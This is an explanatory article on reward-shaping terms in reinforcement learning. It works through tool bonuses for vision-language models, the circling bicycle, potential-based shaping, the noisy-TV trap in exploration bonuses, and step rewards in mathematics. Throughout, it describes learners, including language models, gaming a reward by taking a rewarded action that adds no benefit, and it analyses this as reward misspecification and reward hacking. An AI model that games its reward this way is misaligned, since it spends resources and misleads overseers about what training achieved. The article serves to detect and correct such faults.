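# Shaping rewards that are heavily selected but add no benefit, and how to detect and correct them

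## What a shaping term is and how it can be chosen without helping

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the result a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A shaping term is an extra reward for an intermediate behaviour, such as moving closer to a target, visiting a new place or calling a tool. Designers add it because they expect the behaviour to help the system reach its real goal. Often it does help, but sometimes the system learns to repeat the behaviour in nearly every attempt without reaching the goal any more often than before.

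A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions, and a rollout is one complete attempt at a task. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models, which write text one small fragment (a token) at a time. The model is the policy, each new token is an action, and a full response is a rollout. The reward is typically zero until the response ends, when the model receives a single score, such as 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 if it does not.

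That score is the task reward, the part of the reward that scores the outcome the designer wants. It can differ from the true objective, which is what the designer actually wants. For example, a checker that looks only at final answers gives full marks to a lucky guess. When questions have checkable answers, accuracy on new questions is usually a fair measure of the true objective.

### Why designers add to the task reward

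A policy learns slowly when it is rewarded only at the end, and only for success. Yang and colleagues point out that the chance of producing a correct solution shrinks exponentially with the number of steps it needs. A policy that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a twenty-step solution about 12% of the time and a fifty-step solution about 0.5% of the time. Every other attempt scores zero, even if only the last step was wrong, and the score does not identify the faulty step.

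*DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this problem in a model that can crop and enlarge part of a picture before answering a question about it. In early attempts, the model seldom zoomed in and often picked a poor region when it did, so rewards stayed low and training was unstable. Training could not reinforce good zooms because they hardly ever happened. Among other changes, the team added a tool bonus, a shaping term that rewards the model for calling a tool. In DeepEyes, the model gets this bonus only if its final answer is also correct.

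Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the general arrangement as a sum. The agent trains on the task reward plus the shaping term, while the evaluation counts the task reward alone. With the weight written out, this is

total reward = task reward + weight × shaping term.

Real systems often add several shaping terms at once. The reward in *S1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for scientific images, gives correctness a weight of 0.5, the quality of the reasoning 0.3, avoiding unnecessary tool calls 0.1 and a bonus for using tools 0.1. So one term rewards tool calls and another, with the same weight, penalises unnecessary ones. Other designers have added terms for a response's length, format, style or grammar.

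Yang and colleagues argue that every shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to exploit because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. Bahrpeyma's standard example is a simulated bicycle from 1998 that rode in circles, collecting reward for progress without reaching its goal.

### The pattern

Whether a shaping term has worked depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse. The selection rate is the share of rollouts in which the policy takes the rewarded option. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) measures this for image tools and calls it the tool use ratio. The benefit is how much taking the option changes the true objective, other things equal. The reward uplift is the change in reward associated with taking the option, whatever happens to the true objective.

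The phrase "other things equal" matters because a policy that zooms mainly on hard questions will probably be less accurate in rollouts with a zoom than in rollouts without one, even if every zoom helped. Estimating the benefit requires comparing results on the same questions with zooming available and with it removed.

When a shaping term is chosen without helping, the selection rate is high or rising, the shaping reward rises with it, and the benefit is close to zero. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that three image models call a zoom tool on over 94% of questions and gain at most 3.0 points of accuracy from it. How close to zero the benefit must be is a matter of judgement. Three points are worth having on a hard test, but they are a small gain for a tool used on nearly every question. An average near zero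 can also result from gains on some questions cancelling losses on others.

A high selection rate doesn't by itself indicate a problem, since a useful tool should be used often. Suppose the shaping term rewards zooming in on a picture of a street, and the task is to read the number on a distant bus. The digits may be blurred in the full picture but readable after zooming, in which case the term has encouraged a useful action.

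If the question asks whether it is day or night, the zoom makes no difference to the answer, but it still has a price: Kim and colleagues note that rollouts with a tool call are typically longer, with more turns and more image data to process. The option is useless but costly. Their own run with a tool bonus comes close to this outcome, with a tool call in every rollout and 59.9% accuracy, against 59.2% in a run without the bonus. (This compares two training runs, so it is only a rough guide to the benefit of the tool itself.)

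Cropping can also do harm. If the question asks which of two cars is nearer, a crop around one car leaves out the other, and reasoning that relies on the crop can go wrong. On a second benchmark, which tests judgements of depth and distance, Kim and colleagues measured 74.5% accuracy with the bonus and 76.7% without it. The benchmark has 1,200 questions, so a gap of that size is suggestive but not conclusive.

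### The break-even sum

Why would training favour an option that does no good? Take a tool bonus of the DeepEyes type. A wrong answer pays 0, a correct answer pays 1, and a correct answer reached with the option pays 1 + b. Call the accuracy without the option p₀ and the accuracy with it p₁. The average reward is p₀ without the option and p₁(1 + b) with it, so the option pays better whenever

p₁ > p₀ / (1 + b).

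When accuracy is the same with and without the option, using it always gives a higher average reward, however small b is. With b = 0.1 and 60% accuracy, the average reward is 0.66 with the option and 0.60 without it, so the option adds 0.06 to the reward and has no benefit. The reward favors the option even when it lowers accuracy, as long as accuracy stays above 0.60 / 1.1, or 54.5%. A policy that follows the reward can therefore lose five correct answers in every hundred questions and still get a higher average reward.

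The size of the bonus and the condition attached to it both matter. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the DeepEyes scheme as a baseline, writes the bonus as an unweighted yes-or-no term, so b = 1 if a correct answer scores 1. The table gives the accuracy below which the option no longer increases expected reward.

| Accuracy without the option | b = 0.1, paid only for correct answers | b = 0.1, paid for any answer | b = 1, paid only for correct answers |
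|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86.4% | 85% | 47.5% |
| 60% | 54.5% | 50% | 30% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0% | 5% |

A bonus for any answer, right or wrong, is dangerous on hard questions. At 10% accuracy, the policy could stop answering correctly altogether and lose no reward. Zheng and colleagues give the bonus only when the answer is correct, partly to discourage unnecessary tool calls, and this removes that danger. But a tool call still earns the bonus when the model would have answered correctly without it. The reward therefore favors calling the tool even if this lowers accuracy by up to p₀b / (1 + b). This limit grows with p₀, so it is largest on the questions that the model already answers well. At 95% accuracy, the tool can add at most five points, but the reward would favor calling it even if accuracy fell by 8.6 points.

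If each use of the option subtracts c from the reward and accuracy stays the same, using the option lowers the expected reward once c exceeds p₀b, which is 0.06 in the example with 60% accuracy. When the reward doesn't account for computing time or delay, c is zero and nothing in training discourages useless calls.

The figures so far are averages, but training depends on differences in reward between rollouts. DeepEyes uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common algorithm that samples a group of rollouts on the same question (16 in this case). It computes each rollout's group-relative advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

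If all 16 answers to an easy question are correct and there is no bonus, the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the question. If eight of the 16 rollouts use the tool and receive a bonus of 0.1, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, with a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The advantages are then +1 for the rollouts with the tool and −1 for the rest. A bonus of 0.01 gives the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus.

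On questions that the policy reliably gets right, even a tiny bonus has its full effect on training, and it can only train the policy to call the tool. In groups that mix right and wrong answers, the task reward instead accounts for most of the spread. Zheng and colleagues filtered out questions that the starting model always answered correctly. This protects early training, but the remaining questions can become easy later.

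### Misspecified, but not quite hacked

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward misspecification as any case where the training reward fails to rank outcomes as the true objective would. The pattern qualifies because the true objective ranks two equally accurate policies the same, while the bonus ranks one above the other. Pan and colleagues (2022), whose taxonomy is restated in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), divide such errors into misweighting, ontological errors and scope errors. The pattern fits best under misweighting, since the true objective gives the option itself a weight of zero. Whether it is also reward hacking is less clear. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy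 and lowers the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) counts only results whose true reward falls below that of a base policy, the behaviour that the designer started from. A switch to an option with exactly zero benefit falls just short of both definitions, because it leaves the true reward unchanged. The reward that caused the switch is still hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, which requires only one pair of policies that the proxy ranks the wrong way round. By the break-even calculation, this reward prefers a policy with 56% accuracy that uses the option to one with 60% that does not. If the true objective includes the cost of the tool, switching to the useless option also lowers the true reward.

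In the usual picture of reward hacking, which Skalse and colleagues also draw, the true reward rises for a while and then collapses as the proxy keeps rising. Anyone watching the evaluation scores will notice the collapse, but a useless option doesn't cause one. If accuracy stays at 60% and b at 0.1 while the selection rate climbs from 20% to 100%, the average total reward rises from 0.612 to 0.66, an increase of nearly 8% that looks like progress on a chart. Accuracy may well rise during the same run because the task reward is still teaching the model to answer questions, and people may then credit the tool. Wang and colleagues note more generally that failures of this family rarely look like total task collapse in large models, and they describe policies that amplify traits correlated with high scores but not causally linked to success. Measuring accuracy on the same questions with the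 tool removed would expose a useless tool call, but an ordinary training run doesn't include that measurement.

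## The bicycle that rode in circles

In the best-known early case, the fault was visible in the bicycle's path without any special measurement. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal 1,000 metres from its starting point. The program had to stay upright and go to the right place at the same time. Following behavioural psychology, where trainers teach an animal a simple behaviour before a complicated one, they had the program learn to balance before it learned to drive to the goal.

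The program learned to balance the bicycle without a shaping term. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes a version whose only signal was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. At each time step the program received the bicycle's lean, the angle of its handlebars and how fast both were changing, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. The longest of its first 151 rides was 7 metres, but after an average of about 500 falls it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. A beginner falls within moments of a mistake, so the penalty gives it quick and frequent feedback, while a goal 1,000 metres away gives it almost none.

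The first reward function for the second stage rewarded the program for moving towards the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, which led to the circling in Bahrpeyma's example. Randløv and her colleague fixed this by adding a penalty for heading away from the goal.

### What a lap earns

A simple example shows why circling earned more points than riding to the goal. Suppose the program earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the nearest point is 60 metres closer to the goal than the furthest point, so each lap earns 60 points. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, a direct ride earns 1,000 points and then ends. Seventeen laps earn 1,020 points but have no benefit, because they leave the bicycle where it started, and a program that only circles never reaches the goal.

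The reward per metre doesn't depend on the size of the circle. A lap of radius r earns 2r points over 2πr metres, which is 1/π or about 0.32 points per metre. The direct ride earns 1 point per metre, so circling earns more in total only because it can go on for longer.

How much this matters depends on how heavily the learner discounts later rewards. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. Let x be the fraction of its value that a reward keeps over 1,000 metres of riding. The direct ride then collects a share 1 − x of what an endless straight approach would yield, while endless circling collects about 0.32 of it. Circling is therefore worth more whenever x is above about 0.68, leaving aside any reward for arriving. With steeper discounting the direct ride is worth more, but a beginner may not yet be able to ride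 straight for a kilometre, and a stable loop could then bring it more reward than anything else it can do.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reports a similar fault in a soccer-playing robot. Possession matters in soccer, so the designers rewarded the robot for touching the ball, and it learned to stay beside the ball and touch it repeatedly. If a goal earned 1 point and a touch 0.01 (again, invented figures), a hundred touches would earn as much as a goal and be much easier to achieve.

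*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) gives an even simpler example. A learner on a grid gets 100 points for reaching a goal in the corner and 50 for entering the central square. The 50-point bonus resembles a reward for getting halfway. Without discounting, a route through the centre to the goal earns 150 points, but entering the centre four times earns 200 without reaching the goal.

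These faults suggest a test that a designer can run on paper before any training. The designer picks a sequence of actions that ends in exactly the situation where it began and adds up the shaping term along the way. The sequence has achieved nothing, so a positive total means that the term rewards going round in circles. The bicycle's reward fails this closed-loop test because its shaping term totals 60 points a lap.

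### A reward that makes loops unprofitable

Ng and colleagues found a general form for shaping terms that pass. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a task in which the current state contains everything that matters for what happens next. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. When action a takes the learner from state s to state s′, the shaping term is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

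The learner therefore earns the discounted change in the potential. By their theorem, adding this term to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any potential, even a badly chosen one.

The proof idea is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over three steps from s₀ to s₃, with each step's reward discounted back to the start, the shaping terms are

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
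- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the total is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). This is called a telescoping sum, and after T steps it equals γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. Every policy therefore gets the same amount of shaping reward in the long run, so the task reward alone determines which policy is best.

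For the bicycle, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Without discounting, the half-lap towards the goal earns 60 points, the half-lap away loses 60, and the full lap earns nothing. The same is true of any route that returns to its starting point, just as the climbs and descents of a round-trip hike cancel.

Suppose discounting leaves a reward one lap later with 99% of its value. A lap that starts 1,000 metres from the goal then earns 0.99 × (−1,000) − (−1,000) = 10 points, but a bicycle that could stand still for the same length of time would earn the same 10 points. Endless laps earn 10 + 9.9 + 9.801 and so on, which adds up to 1,000, the same discounted total as a direct ride to the goal. Bahrpeyma makes this point against the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward. Some steps of a loop, and even a whole lap, can earn positive shaping reward, but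 no policy can raise its total by looping. When discounting matters, the closed-loop test should therefore compare looping with waiting in place.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping term outside this form (apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor) may produce a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows something more about the task. Roughly, this is because a shaping term that isn't a difference of potentials can give different totals on two routes between the same pair of states. If it gives 3 points more on the first route, someone could construct a task in which the second route is better by 1 point, and the shaped reward would favour the wrong one.

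So this form is the only one that is safe in every environment, though other shaping terms may still be harmless in a particular one. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* call the result a partial converse because its proof assumes that the transition dynamics are "complete", a technical condition. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. A designer who knows the task well can safely use a wider range of shaping terms than the 1999 theorem allows, but designers are most tempted to add shaping terms when they don't know what the best policy looks like.

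### Endings and action bonuses

The cancellation leaves one term over when an attempt ends, and that term can make training favour the wrong behaviour. Say a fall ends the ride, and the potential of a fallen bicycle is still minus its distance to the goal. Without discounting, a reckless rider who always crashes 100 metres short earns 900 points of shaping reward. A rider who reaches the goal half the time and otherwise falls at the start earns an average of 500. Training will therefore favour the reckless rider unless reaching the goal carries a large reward of its own.

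The standard remedy is to set the potential to zero in every state where an attempt can end. The last step then gives a reward equal to the remaining distance. The reckless rider gets 100 points for the crash and a rider who falls at the start gets 1,000, so every completed attempt totals 1,000. Rewarding a fall is necessary, though it looks perverse, because it makes the totals equal, so that only the task reward distinguishes one attempt from another. Bahrpeyma cites a 2017 result by Grześ that breaking this condition changes the solution the learner reaches, and adds that designers must impose it explicitly when the potential is learned.

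A tool bonus doesn't fit the potential-based form as it stands, because it rewards an action and the potential scores only states. The closed-loop test also needs adapting, since a language model's state is the question plus everything written so far and therefore never recurs. The closest equivalent is to compare two rollouts that start from the same question and end with the same answer, one with a tool call and one without. A potential-based term gives both the same total, but a tool bonus gives the rollout with the tool call a higher one.

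The bonus can be put into the right form by letting the potential be b once the text contains a tool call and 0 before that. Without discounting, the model receives b when it makes the call, but the potential must return to zero at the end, so the final step subtracts b. If training uses only the total reward of each rollout, as in the group-relative calculation described earlier, this version of the bonus adds nothing to any rollout and has no effect. Rewards for single reasoning steps cancel in the same way when each one equals the change in a score. Bahrpeyma describes a later method by Forbes and colleagues that similarly subtracts all of an exploration bonus by the end of the attempt.

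### Safe is not the same as helpful

The theorem establishes which policies are best under the shaped reward, but not how quickly a learner will find one, or whether it will find one at all. Some algorithms keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of how much reward will follow from each action in each state. For these algorithms, Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose Q-values start out at the potential. The shaping therefore acts as a first guess about which states are promising, which saves time if it is good but has to be unlearned if it is bad.

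Potential-based shaping may not speed up learning in policy-gradient methods, which include most current training of language models. These methods estimate from sampled rollouts how to adjust the policy so that expected reward rises. Gupta and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the expected adjustment unchanged and can increase the variance of the estimate. From a given state, the remaining shaping reward has the same total whichever action the policy takes, so on average it doesn't favor any action, but it can still add noise in a finite sample.

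They also compared two ways of using a shaping term on two standard control problems. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole balanced, and the maximum score is 500. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth until it can climb out of a valley, and the best scores are close to 1.

| Problem and shaping term | Term simply added | Term converted to potential form |
|---|---|---|
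| CartPole, bonus for the actions of a good policy | 498.9 | 9.0 |
| CartPole, bonus for the actions of a poor policy | 9.0 | 500 |
| MountainCar, bonus for the actions of a good policy | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, bonus for high speed | 0.63 | 0.00 |

The conversion ruined learning in three of the four cases, including both in which the advice was good. These failures don't contradict the theorem. Three of these terms reward actions, and Gupta and colleagues had to extend the formula to cover them, by subtracting the bonus for the current action from the discounted bonus for the next one. They attribute the failures to this. If the bonus is 1 and γ is 0.99, a learner that takes the right action twice in a row receives 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the converted term penalizes it for continuing to do well. By the same arithmetic, a bonus for bad actions becomes a small penalty for repeating them,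 which may be why the converted term did so well with bad advice.

The result for speed is harder to explain this way, because a car's speed is part of its state and a potential can depend on it directly. The score was still 0.00. The gradient result may explain this. If the converted term gives no guidance on average, the learner is left with a reward that it hardly ever reaches. The unconverted bonuses for speed and for good actions are not safe in the theorem's sense, but the speed bonus got the car out of the valley in many attempts, and the bonus for good actions came close to the maximum on both problems. Gupta and colleagues' own method, which learns how much weight to give the shaping term, scored at least 475 on CartPole and 0.90 on MountainCar with both good and bad advice.

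In the idealised setting, adding the same constant to every potential cannot affect which policy is best, because it changes every policy's total shaping reward by the same amount. But Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that such a shift measurably improved potential-based shaping when the agents learned with neural networks.

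## Exploration bonuses in Atari games

The bicycle could keep gaining reward by circling forever because every lap earned the same 60 points. An exploration bonus is a shaping term that rewards a learner for reaching situations it has seldom met, and it is meant to shrink as those situations become familiar. A learner that goes round in circles should soon run out of bonus and try something else. But some bonuses don't fade as intended, and even one that does can distract a learner from points it could easily have scored.

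Researchers have tested these bonuses mainly on games for the Atari 2600 console, with the game's score as the task reward. The standard hard case is Montezuma's Revenge, where the player searches a maze of 24 rooms for keys and treasure. Even in perfect play, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The simplest exploration method, ε-greedy, usually takes the action that currently looks best but occasionally takes a random one. It rarely gets far in this game. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, note that a player acting entirely at random leaves the first room only once every few million steps.

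### Two ways to measure novelty

The most direct method is to count visits. On the nth visit to a state, the learner receives a bonus of 1/√n, which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. But in a video game, exactly the same screen rarely recurs, so nearly every count would be 1.

Pseudo-counts solve this with a model that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. If the model gives a screen probability ρ, and would give it ρ′ after seeing it once more, the pseudo-count is

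N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose a screen has appeared once in 100 frames. Its probability is 1/100 before the extra viewing and 2/101 after it, so the formula gives N = 1, the true count. With a good model, a new screen that resembles many old ones also gets a high count, so it gets a small bonus.

The other method measures surprise. A model predicts the next screen from the current screen and the chosen action, and the bonus is the squared prediction error. Predicting every pixel works badly, so most versions first reduce the screen to a short list of numbers called features. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) learns its features by predicting which action led from one screen to the next, so they tend to represent the parts of the screen that the player can affect.

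Random Network Distillation (RND), from Burda and colleagues, replaces predicting the future with an artificial problem. One neural network, with random, fixed settings, turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the player has visited. The second network's error is small on screens like those it has trained on and large on unfamiliar ones, so it can serve as the bonus.

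### Where a bonus made the task solvable

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. Its only task reward was 1 point for reaching the goal. With that reward alone, it never found the goal in any trial, so it had no reward to learn from. With a prediction-error bonus added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

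RND produced similar gains in some Atari games. On Montezuma's Revenge, the average score was 8,152 with the bonus and 2,497 without it, while the average human scores 4,753. On Venture, another game with rare rewards, the average was 1,859 with the bonus and 0 without it. The bonus made little difference on Solaris (3,282 with it, 3,387 without), and the agent scored no points in Pitfall! with or without it.

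In the maze study, Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the exploration bonus alone, without the game score. With one choice of features, these agents still outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games. The suggested explanation is that designers use new places and events to lead players through a game, so seeking novelty often means making progress. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, novelty was only weakly linked to progress, and the agents could do worse than a random player.

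### The noisy television

The team also used the same maze to show how a bonus can fail. They added a television and an action that let the agent switch it to a random channel. This was a literal version of the noisy-TV problem, an old thought experiment in which a learner rewarded for surprise keeps watching a source of unpredictable images.

The trap works because experience can't remove all prediction error. It reduces error that comes from having seen too few similar cases, but not error that comes from randomness in the outcome. If the model has to predict a fair coin toss, coded as 0 or 1, its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, however many it has seen. An agent that keeps tossing coins can therefore collect the bonus indefinitely, as the bicycle agent did by riding laps.

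The television slowed learning drastically, though in some long runs the agent eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* compares the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine. Changing the channel earns the agent a high reward but brings it no closer to the goal.

An ordinary game can contain the same trap. In their RND experiments, Burda and colleagues also tested a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen of Montezuma's Revenge. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game's controller sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the new one, a common precaution against memorised play. Near a doorway, the model couldn't predict which room the next screen would show, so crossing the doorway kept earning the bonus, as watching the television did. This agent scored 400 points, about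 a sixth of the score without a bonus.

OpenAI overstated RND's resistance to the noisy-TV problem when it called the method immune. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that both RND and curiosity based on ICM's features were vulnerable in Space Invaders and Mario when an added action brought up random photographs. RND should avoid the problem because its fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen, but a photograph that the agent has never seen is still novel, so a large enough supply keeps the bonus high.

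Even without a television in the environment, RND agents that had collected all the points they could reliably get often kept putting themselves in danger, for instance by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that this happens because dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore stay rare in the agent's experience.

### One learner, sixty games

Early results on bonuses were hard to compare because researchers used different learning algorithms and amounts of training. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) held these constant, and their later study, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), extended the comparison to 60 games. They used one learner, Rainbow, which estimates Q-values and combines several earlier improvements.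 They trained it for 200 million frames per game, either with ε-greedy exploration alone or with one of four bonuses: RND, ICM and two kinds of pseudo-count. The table gives average scores over five runs and includes only one of the two pseudo-count methods.

| Game | No bonus | RND | Pseudo-count | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge (hard) | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,796 |
| Gravitar (hard) | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,333 |
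| Venture (hard) | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,556 |
| Private Eye (hard) | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 26,364 |
| Chopper Command (easy) | 12,578 | 2,675 | 12,133 | 11,595 |
| Up'n Down (easy) | 38,976 | 22,559 | 14,959 | 24,751 |
| Enduro (easy) | 2,153 | 2,176 | 2,185 | 32 |
| Seaquest (easy) | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 15,470 |

"Hard" games here are those where exploration is difficult and rewards are rare. On Montezuma's Revenge, RND raised the score more than sixfold. On the other six hard games, Ali Taïga and colleagues found no meaningful gain from any bonus, and on Gravitar every bonus lowered the score by at least a quarter. On easy games, bonuses produced some large gains, such as the pseudo-count's on Seaquest, but also large losses. RND lowered the score on Chopper Command by 79%. Across all 60 games, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

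An earlier paper, *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), reports faster learning with a prediction-error bonus in tests on 14 Atari games, but a lower score on Q*bert. The prediction model couldn't adapt quickly to a dramatic change in the game, so nearly every state earned about the same bonus, which gave the learner no guidance.

In Venture, the benefit of the RND bonus depended heavily on the learner. In the RND experiments, the learner without a bonus scored 0, so the bonus appeared to account for the entire score. Rainbow scored 1,592 without a bonus and slightly less with RND. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's memory may already provide the same benefit as the bonus, because it replays rare but important events more often. They acknowledge in the 2019 version that they used only the bonus and left out other techniques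 that had been critical to RND's best results, so their comparison does not fully test RND.

Researchers set the weight of a bonus by its score on Montezuma's Revenge and then usually tested it only on the other hard games. This procedure selects for heavy exploration, and it helped hide the losses because it doesn't measure how much the bonus lowers scores in games like Chopper Command.

Ali Taïga and colleagues repeated the search for the best RND and pseudo-count weights on five other games: Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q*bert and Breakout. The pseudo-count's weight fell to a fifth of its old value, while RND's stayed the same. Scores improved on the five games used for tuning, but the bonuses still gave little benefit outside a few games. So tuning on one game did more to hide the bonuses' weakness than to cause it.

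### A constraint on the weight

A fixed bonus weight has to suit both the start of training, when the learner has found no points, and the end, when it may know where most of them are. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, let the weight change during training. Their method maximises the task reward plus the bonus, subject to the constraint that the policy's task return (the total task reward, with later rewards discounted) is as high as that of the best policy trained on task reward alone.

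Nobody knows the best possible return in advance, so the method trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as a yardstick. The main policy trains on

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus.

The multiplier α sets the balance. Relative to the task reward, the bonus has a weight of 1/(1 + α), so it counts in full when α is 0 and for a tenth when α is 9. During training, the method updates α by the rule

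new α = old α − step size × (task return of main policy − task return of yardstick policy).

Suppose α is 1, the step size is 0.01, the main policy earns 80 points, and the yardstick policy earns 100. The difference is −20, so α rises to 1.2 and the relative weight of the bonus falls from 0.50 to about 0.45. If the main policy earns more than the yardstick, α falls and the bonus gains weight. To reduce the data needed, the two policies take turns playing and each learns from the other's games, which requires them to remain similar.

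Chen and colleagues first tried the method on a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom. Markers appeared at new random places in the corridor each episode, which kept it novel. The corridor distracted an agent with an ordinary RND bonus, which did worse than an agent with no bonus. With the constraint, α fell during the first half million steps, levelled off when the agent found the goal, and later rose, so the agent explored first and then collected points. This agent did slightly better than the one with no bonus.

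They then compared methods on 61 Atari games by probability of improvement, which is roughly the chance that one method beats another on a randomly chosen game. Plain RND had only a 0.49 chance of beating training on the task reward alone. Adding the constraint raised this to 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.67. The constrained method also had a 0.59 chance of beating a simpler remedy, which reduces the weight on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, but in Carnival it fell late on and the score jumped. A schedule of steady reduction would have missed that gain.

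The improvement did not come with lower scores on hard games. On the games where plain RND beats no bonus, the constrained method scored slightly higher on average, but the uncertainty was too large to call this a gain. The improvements were less consistent when ICM replaced RND.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the method might work for other shaping terms, since it doesn't depend on novelty. It would miss options that are useless but harmless. In a game, time spent on a useless action usually loses points, so the yardstick outscores the policy and α rises. But if tool calls carry no penalty, a call that never changes an answer leaves the task return the same, so the constraint is satisfied and the policy can keep collecting the bonus.

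### Novelty bonuses for language models

Language models explore mainly through randomness in the choice of tokens, as Yang and colleagues explain, and many teams add a reward for keeping that randomness high. According to *Count Counts* (2025), Atari-style bonuses are hard to use here because responses vary in length and the number of possible actions is huge. Researchers have nevertheless adapted several, including RND and visit counts.

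*CDE* (2025) describes a bonus for responses to which the model assigned low probability. Adding the bonus directly to the task reward could make training unstable, so the method caps it at the size of the task reward divided by a constant κ. If a wrong answer scores −1 and κ is 2, a wrong answer scores at most −0.5, even with the full bonus. If a wrong answer scores 0, the cap is also 0, and only correct answers can earn the bonus, as in DeepEyes. The bonus then can't help on a question where every attempt fails.

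*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares two versions of an agent that retrieves paragraphs to answer questions, to test whether training expands the range of problems it can solve. One version received 1 point for a correct answer and nothing else. The other also received 0.1 points if no other rollout in the batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs, whether or not its answer was correct. The range expanded more without the bonus, but this is weak evidence against it because a hardware conflict stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of its 1,000 steps. It is still plausible, as the paper proposes, that the bonus for variety had little to add because the model already produced 40 to 45 different sequences of search queries per question before training.

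## Rewards for single reasoning steps in mathematics

In mathematics, designers can reward each step for being correct, which is more direct than a novelty bonus that rewards unusual responses whether or not they are good. A process reward model is a neural network trained to score every step of a solution, not only the final answer. In principle, this helps with the long solutions that sparse rewards handle badly, because a solution with one mistake can lose reward for that step and keep it for the correct ones. But the network can also give high scores to steps that contribute nothing to the solution.

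### How step scores enter the reward

Training a process reward model requires solutions with every step labeled correct or incorrect. People can write the labels, as they did for the public dataset PRM800K, but this is slow and expensive. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, generated them automatically. A language model wrote eight continuations from each step, and the step counted as correct if any of them reached the right answer. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), automatic labels can still be worse than human ones.

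This labelling rule is lenient. If each continuation from a given point has a 20% chance of succeeding, at least one of eight will succeed about 83% of the time. The rule also measures how promising the solution is so far, not what the latest step contributed. A step such as "Let us continue" leaves the problem as solvable as it was, so it will usually get the same label as the step before it.

Once trained, the process reward model reads the question and the solution so far, then gives the latest step a score between 0 and 1. The simplest way to use the scores is to add them up:

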